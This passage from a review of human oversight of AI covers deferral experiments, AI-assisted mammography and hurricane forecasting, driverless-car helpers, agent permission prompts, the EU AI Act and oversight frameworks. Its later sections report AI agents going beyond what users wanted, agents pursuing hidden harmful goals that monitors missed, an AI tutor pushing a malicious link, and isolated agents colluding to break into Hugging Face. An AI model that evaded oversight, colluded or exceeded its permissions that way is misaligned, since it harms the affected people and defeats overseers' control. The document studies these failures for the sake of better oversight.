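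Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared the two arrangements. They asked 449 online workers to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible answers for each. Some workers could hand any photograph to an AI without seeing its answer. In the reverse arrangement, the AI handed a worker every photograph for which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

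| Arrangement | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that passed photographs to people | 87.0% |

The researchers calculated the last figure afterwards by pairing the AI with each of 146 people who had classified all 100 photographs. Only three pairs did worse than the AI alone. A perfect division of the photographs would have given 89.9%, so the simple threshold achieved more than three-quarters of the possible gain.

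People were willing to use the AI but handed it the wrong photographs. Among photographs that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, how often people handed one over was almost unrelated to its difficulty. In a second experiment, participants told to keep a photograph only if they were certain of the answer handed over 34% of photographs instead of 13%, but their accuracy was 76.7%, about the same as the AI's. When photographs went to the AI automatically unless the person claimed certainty, accuracy was 77.5%. People consistently handed over photographs that felt difficult, but on hard photographs that feeling was a poor guide to actual difficulty. In a third experiment, telling people the right answer and the AI's answer after each photograph did not help.

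This is good evidence against letting people decide case by case whether they or the machine should answer. It is weaker evidence against anomaly spotting, because participants had to judge the limits of their own ability, whereas an anomaly spotter judges whether a case is unusual for the AI. The photographs came from the database the AI was trained on, and participants had no extra information about them.

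### When the AI is much better than the people

The AI in that experiment led people by only about five points. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger lead in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered factual knowledge, hard science, reasoning puzzles and long texts. Three of the sources were transcripts in which people had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

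GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers used its most common answer. They also collected three to five answers per question from 420 online workers and used the majority answer. They dropped one source on which the model was right 98.3% of the time, used 40% of the remaining questions to set thresholds, and tested the rules on the other 952.

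The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the workers on 49.9%. The best rules for combining them reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a rule that always picked the correct answer when the two disagreed would have added no more than about nine points. Some of that gain was probably out of reach for any rule, because two guessers will often disagree on a yes/no question, and one of them will then be right by luck.

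The two best rules used the workers' confidence as well as the AI's, so whenever the AI's confidence was low, workers had to answer before the rule could choose between their answer and the AI's. The rule that used only the AI's confidence reached 69.2%.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, workers who saw its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% without help and 37.7% for the AI alone. About two-thirds of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where the workers' accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the AI had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The help mostly led people to accept good answers, but review is useful only if people also reject bad ones.

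In another version, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and sent the rest to people. This helped with questions that required looking up several facts, but it got every answer wrong on the suspicious-assistant transcripts. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The reviewing AI split the task into ten questions about gardening, so it never asked anyone about the link.

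Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is choosing which questions to give to people. Their results support this, but the study used one model and workers without expert training, and the researchers say experts might do very differently. The study was also far too small to confirm a gain of 0.4 points. Its most useful finding may be that people and the AI sometimes made different types of mistakes. In the tutoring transcripts, people noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, and the AI detected suspicious links that people missed. A hospital or company could use such a pattern to divide cases by type, without relying on anyone's confidence.

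### Deferral in breast screening

Medical researchers have tested deferral on better-trained people. CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google presented in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023), learns from past cases at which AI scores clinicians do better than the AI. On records from British breast screening, where two people normally read each mammogram, it gave 25% fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers calculated these results from readings clinicians had already made, so they did not test how clinicians would behave if they received only deferred cases.

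A later Swedish trial, MASAI, tested a more cautious arrangement in actual screening. Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening with two readers or to screening in which an AI scored each mammogram first. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read each of the others. Radiologists in the AI group made about 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening. They could also see the AI's results, so the choice of cases may explain only part of the increase in cancers found.

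In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI chose only which ones a second radiologist would also read. This saves less work than letting the AI decide cases alone, but a radiologist can still notice mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

### The mistakes that software is sure of

A system that sends only its low-confidence cases to a reviewer will not send a case it is confidently wrong about. The newborn's scan in the earlier example got the same top probability as an ordinary scan, so any threshold that sent one to a reviewer would send both. Recalibrating the probabilities would not help, because the two scans would still have equal scores.

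Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating the AI's confidence on the suspicious-assistant transcripts, and none separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.5). On one set of transcripts, in which AI agents did office work and some also pursued a hidden harmful goal, the AI was highly confident but wrong about 40% of the time.

An AI is sometimes less confident when it makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Fügener and colleagues repeated their test with low-resolution photographs, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. Passing its least confident cases to people, who were right 48.1% of the time, still raised accuracy by up to nine points. The researchers found the best confidence threshold by trying many on the same data, but every threshold below 95% gave higher accuracy than the AI or the people alone. Low confidence seems to be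 a useful warning when an input is degraded, but much less useful when the input looks clear and the software misclassifies it.

Learned deferral can do better because it can use the scan itself as well as the software's confidence. If past records show that the software is confidently wrong about patients with a plate in the skull, the deferral system can learn to send those scans to a reviewer. But it can't learn to do this for a kind of scan that isn't in the records.

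Random audits can reveal a type of mistake that the software makes confidently and nobody has noticed. The hospital sends a person a random sample of the scans the software would have kept. If one kept scan in 200 contains such a mistake, an audit of 200 scans has a 63% chance of including at least one, and an audit of 600 has a 95% chance. If the mistake occurs on one scan in 5,000, an audit of 600 has only an 11% chance. Audits also do little for the patients themselves, since checking 2% of scans catches about 2% of the mistakes.

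The radiologist who audits the software should have the confirmed diagnosis, because her own reading is a poor standard for judging it. By the earlier figures for routine scans, she would disagree with the software on about 23 of 200 and be wrong in about 20 of those. If she records her own reading before learning the diagnosis, the audit also provides evidence that learned deferral lacks about how well she reads the scans the software normally handles itself.

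An independent detector can check every scan and flag unfamiliar ones even when the software is confident. But a detector based on the software's output probabilities mostly reflects the software's confidence, and a separate model may fail on the same cases as the software. Even the best detector in the sorting-machine tests missed many unfamiliar items. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for signs of confident error in a model's internal activity, but did not test this.

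### Teaching reviewers where the system fails

The hospital could also leave the choice with the reviewer and teach her the software's weak spots. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, list reasons for leaving the final decision with her. She may have information the software lacks, she can adapt when working conditions change, and she may notice errors nobody predicted. They taught online workers with chosen examples, and after each one the workers wrote a rule for when to rely on the AI. About half identified the AI's weak spots, and their answers improved. The researchers simulated the AI because the real model they first examined had only a few small areas of error, which would have made the lessons hard to test.

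Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the lessons for real models. Their program searches past cases for groups in which people wrongly rely on the AI or wrongly ignore it. A language model then describes each group in words, such as "highway during the night". People practise on an example from each group, learn whether they and the AI were right, and read the advice for that group.

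The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks: spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, and answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Each condition had about 50 people.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

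The lessons helped on the traffic lights, where people and the AI were equally good, but not on the exam questions, where the AI led by 20 points. The second task is closer to the radiologist's position. The researchers attribute the failure on the exam questions to the size of the AI's lead and its convincing explanations. The rules may also have been too vague to show people which answers to doubt. One was that the AI was often wrong on topics such as algebra, biology, public relations and statistics.

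Showing people the advice for each case while they worked, without lessons, did not clearly help on either task. On the exam questions, it seemed to lower accuracy from 75.0% to 69.8%, though that difference could be due to chance.

Lessons of this kind can cover only weaknesses that someone has already found, and the hospital can guard against many of those without relying on the reviewer's memory. If it knows that the software misreads scans of patients with a plate in the skull, and a program can recognise the plate, it can automatically send all such scans to a person. Teaching is more useful when only the reviewer can notice the warning sign, such as a line in the patient's notes or something the patient tells her.

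## How have reviewers' jobs been redesigned, and what do the rules require?

Several kinds of organisation have already moved reviewers away from routine cases. The six examples below differ mainly in who notices that a case is unusual.

| Job | What people did before | What they do now | Who notices the unusual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting (US) | Built routine forecasts from several models | Start from a blended forecast and concentrate on severe weather | The forecaster |
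| Breast screening | Two radiologists read every mammogram | An AI sorts the mammograms, and radiologists give some of them less attention | The AI and the radiologists |
| Driverless cars | A safety driver watched the road | A remote helper answers the car's questions | The car |
| Product risk review at Meta | Staff assessed product changes | Software assesses most changes, and staff assess novel ones | The product team and the software |
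| Ship-broking analysis | Analysts compiled trade figures | Analysts audit an algorithm's figures | The analyst |
| Programming with AI agents | Programmers wrote the code | They approve or interrupt the agent's actions | The programmer, and increasingly software |

### Weather forecasters

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service now start from the National Blend of Models, which combines the output of many models and corrects for their usual errors. The agency says this gives forecasters more time for high-impact weather and for advising emergency managers. *An Update on Recent Development with the National Blend of Models* (Levine, Rudack and colleagues, 2024) describes the same aim of spending less time producing forecasts and more time explaining hazards.

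Evidence from before the blend supports this division of work. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) checked forecasts by staff at the national Weather Prediction Center. For next-day rainfall of an inch or more, the forecasters improved on the two main American models by 20% to 40% over two decades. When they changed a model's temperature forecast by 8°F or more, they usually improved it a lot, much as large adjustments to sales forecasts did better than small ones. But they did not beat the best guidance that combined many model runs and corrected their errors, which is roughly what forecasters start from today. These forecasters were still doing the routine work, so the study can't show whether people get better at severe weather when they stop doing routine forecasts.

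Hurricane forecasting gives a more recent comparison. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center look at the output of many models and issue an official forecast of each storm's path and strength every six hours. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that in 2025, at 12 to 72 hours ahead, an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the forecasters did. In the eastern Pacific, it was better at 48 to 120 hours. It was also ahead of the official path forecasts in the 2026 season up to 6 September, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

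The forecasters did better on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) in a day. From 2023 to 2025 they detected more of these cases than the models did and had a higher critical success index, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the sum of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. For example, a forecaster who predicts six of ten rapid intensifications and raises two false alarms scores 6/12, or 0.5. The index leaves out cases where a forecaster correctly predicted no rapid intensification, so it doesn't give the false-flag rate that the net-gain formula needs.

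This is probably the best field evidence that people can add something on rare and dangerous cases. The forecasters saw the models' output before deciding, so the finding is that forecasters with models did better than the models alone. DeepMind's model became available only during the 2025 season, so we can learn little about it from a comparison over three years. The forecasters also missed their accuracy target in 2025, when about one Atlantic forecast in ten involved rapid intensification. Their average error in predicting a storm's strength two days ahead was 13.7 knots, against a target of 10.

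AI models learn from past weather, so a storm stronger than any in the record is clearly an out-of-distribution input. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all Category 3 to 5 storms from an AI model's training data and then tested it on Category 5 storms. The model forecast them as much weaker than they were. It did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, which shows that it could apply what it had learned in one region to another. An emergency manager who relied on the model trained without any strong storms would have been falsely reassured about the most dangerous ones.

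Newer models may be less prone to this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes* (2026) tested three leading AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two already in operational use were more accurate than the European Centre's physics-based forecasts, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than globally. This is good evidence about severe storms but weaker evidence about unprecedented ones, because most severe storms resemble an earlier storm.

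An AI model can also be much better at one part of a forecast than another. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the European Centre's AI model predicted the paths of storms in 2025 better than the official forecast did but had basically no skill in predicting their strength, so a forecaster who trusted it on paths would have been wrong to trust it on wind speeds.

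Forecasters have an advantage over the radiologist because they can compare models that work in different ways. A physics-based model solves equations for the atmosphere and, unlike a model trained on past storms, doesn't need examples of similar ones. Wallace Hogsett explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the two kinds of model make different types of error, which helps forecasters judge how uncertain a forecast is. He also says that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. That may be true over many seasons, but the 2025 results for storm paths don't support it.

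### Breast screening with AI triage

The first results of the Swedish MASAI trial, in which an AI's score decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, did not show whether single readers were missing cancers that a second reader would have caught.

In The Lancet in 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported on a trial comparing cancer screening that used AI with ordinary double reading. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse, and it met that standard. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups received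 a clear result.

The trial is strong evidence for a redesign in which a person still reads every case, but it can't show how this redesign would perform on an unfamiliar kind of image.

The German PRAIM study allows a more direct comparison between people and software. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose to use a viewer with AI. The AI labelled a little over half of the mammograms as normal, marking them as probably needing little attention. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed a "safety net" alert asking the radiologist to look again.

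Each side therefore had a chance to catch the other's mistakes:

- The safety net raised an alert on 3,959 mammograms. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer.
- Radiologists were suspicious of 8,032 mammograms that the AI had labelled normal, and sent them to a meeting of specialists for further discussion. Twenty of these women turned out to have cancer.

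About one in 19 of the software's alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 400 of the radiologists' doubts. The software wasn't necessarily twenty times better at noticing errors, because the AI had already labelled the easiest mammograms normal, leaving few cancers among them for a radiologist to find. The label may also have made radiologists less suspicious. Still, doubting the AI's "normal" label rarely led to a cancer diagnosis, although 20 women probably benefited from it.

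In this arrangement the machine monitors the person, as Fitts and his colleagues suggested in 1951. It directs the radiologist to cases where she and the software disagree, so it doesn't depend on her staying alert through thousands of normal images. But the safety net can't help with a kind of cancer that the software doesn't recognise.

Overall, screening with the AI viewer found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and screening without it found 5.7. The radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomised trial like MASAI, even though the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups. PRAIM also didn't measure interval cancers, so it couldn't count the cancers that both the radiologists and the AI had missed.

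### Remote helpers for driverless cars

The first driverless cars on public roads carried a safety driver, who watched the road and took over when something went wrong. This job was purely anomaly spotting, and it proved hard to do. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television programme on her phone. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), notes that investigators blamed the distraction and found that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was paying attention.

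Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses remote helpers instead. When a car is unsure about a situation, it sends a question and pictures to a person, who might confirm which lane is open. The helper advises the car, which still does the driving. Nobody has to stare at an uneventful road, but the car must detect when it needs help.

This worked badly when many cars met the same problem at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a helper to confirm. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some stopped cars added to the congestion. The company then paused its service.

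A backlog can build suddenly. Suppose a company's helpers can answer 100 questions a minute, and its cars normally send 50. If a power cut triples the rate to 150, the backlog grows by 50 questions a minute. After ten minutes, a car would wait about five minutes for an answer, even though the helpers are working as fast as before. The company planned for the average day, but the power cut caused many cars to send questions at the same time.

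Other kinds of deferral can fail in the same way. If the radiologist's hospital buys a new scanner and the detector flags every image from it as unfamiliar, the software will send her every scan on the first morning. A hospital should therefore decide beforehand what to do when too many cases arrive, such as taking the software out of use and calling in more radiologists.

Waymo said it had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could decide what to do without human confirmation. This seems reasonable for dark traffic lights, since the cars apparently handled most of them correctly. But each time a company removes a type of question, it gives up a chance for a person to notice an error in how the car has interpreted the situation.

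### Risk reviewers at Meta and analysts in shipping

For years, Meta's staff have assessed whether changes to its products could invade privacy or harm users. In May 2025 NPR, citing internal documents, reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. The team developing a product would fill in a questionnaire, and software would usually respond at once with a decision and a list of requirements. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep people for "novel and complex issues".

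This makes anomaly spotting company policy, but whether it works depends on how the company identifies a novel issue. The software relies on information from the product team, which wants to launch and has few privacy experts. If a new feature creates a risk that the questionnaire doesn't ask about, the software will probably classify the feature as routine, just as New Zealand's insurance software would accept a new kind of claim that looked like a rugby injury.

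NPR also reported that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Neither the company nor NPR gave figures on how often the software's assessments matched the staff's. Meta could test this by having staff assess a random sample of the changes the software had approved, without telling them its decision.

The ship-broking analysts, by contrast, looked for the errors themselves. *Augmenting the algorithm* (Grønsund and Aanestad, 2020) follows a company that introduced an algorithm to work out, from ships' position signals, where they were carrying cargo. Analysts had compiled this information before the algorithm was introduced. Afterwards, some of them audited its output against what they knew from other sources and helped to change the algorithm when they found mistakes.

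When the radiologist overrides the software on one scan, the software will make the same mistake on the next similar scan, but when an analyst finds that the algorithm has misread a type of voyage and the company corrects it, the mistake stops. Finding one such error can therefore be worth much more than its value under the formula in the second section, which includes only the case in front of the reviewer.

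The study describes how the work changed, but not how many errors the analysts found or missed. The analysts could audit the algorithm because they had once done its work. If the company later hires people who have only ever audited the algorithm, it will face the problem Bainbridge described.

### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running code and searching the web. Many ask the user for permission before taking an action that could do harm. The user's job is then to notice the rare request she should refuse.

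Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this arrangement wears down the abilities it relies on. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which the researchers call approval fatigue. To judge a request, a user needs to keep in mind what the agent is trying to do, what it has done so far and what might follow from this step. The agent produces this information faster than the user can read it, and spreads it across plans, messages and tool outputs. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is right if it passes its tests.

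Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk specific to systems that learn from their users. If a developer trains a system on users' approvals, an approval that a tired user gave without reading teaches the system that the action was acceptable.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests, according to *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the approval rate isn't in itself evidence of carelessness, but a person who agrees 93 times in 100 has little reason to expect the next request to be different. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem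 to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, although the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

The company's alternative is a second model that decides which actions to block. In the company's own tests, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Users would have to refuse more than four in five of those 52 actions to catch more than the model did, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of users and the model on the same actions.

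Approval prompts can't help when nobody is watching the agents or when the agents find a way to act without triggering one. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press reports, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face gave the first public warning on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

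METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August after an independent investigation that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Reading the messages and files at ten seconds each would take one person more than 190 hours. But the number of messages between isolated agents should have been zero, so a simple count could have raised an alarm if someone had thought to record them. The total was implausible in the same way as the two-litre bleed.

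### What the EU's rules ask of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that requires anomaly spotting. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the risk, the people who do this must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it so that they can detect and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
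- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July has postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which would normally include the radiologist's software.

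Article 14 doesn't set a hit rate or specify how to measure one. A hospital could give its radiologist a good display, a training course and a stop button, and comply with much of the article even if she noticed only one anomaly in ten. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria for compliance are hard to turn into tests.

The EDPS paper, published in September 2025, offers practical advice and expressly doesn't interpret the law. Most of it examines assumptions that organisations make about oversight. It warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, because many systems can't assess the limits of their own abilities, and even one that calculates high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case on. Its example is Babylon Health's symptom-checking chatbot in Britain, which failed to detect signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks. The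 paper recommends building systems that halt or change what they are doing when conditions fall outside their design.

Another assumption is that the reviewer has the power to override the system. In Poland, advisers at job centres were formally allowed to change the category that an algorithm gave each unemployed person. But they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to change it, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An adviser who noticed an obvious mistake might therefore have left it alone.

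The EDPS supports several of the measures covered earlier, including planting test cases and showing reviewers examples of system failures during training. It also recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions. The second person can work after the first, knowing what the first decided, or in parallel without that knowledge.

The rule for combining the two opinions matters a great deal. Suppose two radiologists each flag 80% of anomalies and 5% of routine scans, with the margins from the second section, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the department acts when either of them flags a scan, they catch 96% of the anomalies but take over nearly 10% of the routine scans. The loss grows from 16 correct decisions per 10,000 scans with one radiologist to 48 with two. If the department acts only when both flag a scan, they catch 64% of the anomalies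 and take over only 0.25% of the routine scans, for a gain of about 17 correct decisions. The gain would be smaller in practice because real radiologists tend to find the same routine scans odd. The scheme also needs two people to look at every scan.

The EDPS says systems should provide confidence scores, but Park and colleagues found that high scores raised people's trust more than low scores reduced it. The EDPS also suggests reviewing a sample of decisions and checking more of those where the system's confidence is low. Part of the sample should still be random, to catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

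### Green's objection

Green thinks rules like these ask for something people can't do. The 41 policies he examined take three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and an organisation can usually satisfy these by having someone approve the output. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement. The rest emphasise that staff are free to depart from the algorithm.

He finds that "meaningful" has three parts in these policies, and that the evidence is against each. Reviewers must be able to override the system, but their overrides usually make decisions worse. They must understand how the system works, but explanations often make them more likely to trust it when it is wrong. They must also avoid relying on it too much, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

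His second objection is that human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff and, when people worry about errors, point to the staff who check it. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame those staff. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

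He adds that even perfect reviewers would not solve every problem, because if a government uses an accurate system to do something unjust, good review helps the government continue.

Green therefore proposes that institutions justify an algorithm before using it. In the first stage, an agency would write a report explaining why the decision is suitable for an algorithm, why this algorithm is trustworthy and what evidence shows that its form of human oversight works. Some uses would be off limits, and he cites campaigns to ban facial recognition and predictive policing. In the second stage, the agency would publish the report and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. This would make the agency's leaders responsible for the decision, whereas most current policies leave responsibility with the human reviewer.

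Most of Green's evidence, like the records of overrides at work, counts more against re-judging every case than against anomaly spotting. Green thinks that if an algorithm leaves out something important, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. This is good advice when someone knows what is missing, but an agency can't add a factor that nobody has thought of. Catching cases where such a factor matters is the main reason to keep a human reviewer.

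Some of the rules he describes could also penalise a good anomaly spotter. Guidance from European and British data-protection bodies suggests that if a reviewer agrees with a system too often, the decision should count as solely automated. The EDPS treats it as a warning sign that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases. But a radiologist who follows the best rule for a d′ of 2.5 flags about one scan in 100 and leaves the other 99 to the software. Her agreement rate is almost the same as that of someone who approves everything without looking. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to check which cases she flagged, for example by adding test cases with known answers.

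Green's demand for evidence also has a drawback. If a public hospital couldn't use the software until it proved that its oversight worked, patients would meanwhile get 762 more wrong results per 10,000 scans, on the invented figures from the second section. An agency could reduce this harm by running the system on real cases without acting on its output, and measuring the reviewers during that trial. Green would probably reply that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters when a government makes decisions about people, though that argument is stronger for courts than for radiology departments.

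### Oversight in three layers

The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues accepts much of this criticism. It treats oversight as a job for an organisation and divides it into at least three layers:

1. In real-time oversight, someone monitors individual outputs and can change or stop them before they do harm. The radiologist who corrects a report for one patient works in this layer.
2. In systemic oversight, people look at results across many cases and change the system, the task or the organisation. A developer who notices drift and retrains the software is an example.
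3. In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to order retraining.

People in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then watch what happens next. They can also pass a problem on. In the radiology example, the radiologist overrides a wrong output and reports the pattern. A safety officer studies the pattern, a governance committee restricts the software to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and tells the vendor. One person may have a role in more than one layer.

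This division suits the different kinds of anomaly, since a newborn's scan belongs to the real-time layer and drift to the systemic one. The San Francisco backlog also shows why an organisation needs both layers. The helpers could answer one car at a time, but only the company's engineers could reduce the number of questions.

Gaube and colleagues tried their template for describing oversight on four jobs: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what showed that two official overseers could each assume the other would act. The exercise tested whether people could fill in the template and learn something from it, but not whether organisations with three layers of oversight catch more errors than those with one.

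Adding layers doesn't remove the limits of each one. A compliance officer, for example, can act only on what others report. The framework is least complete for AI agents. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents work together, and suggest that organisations may need to restrict in advance what the agents can do. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, this would have meant controls that kept them isolated even when nobody was watching.
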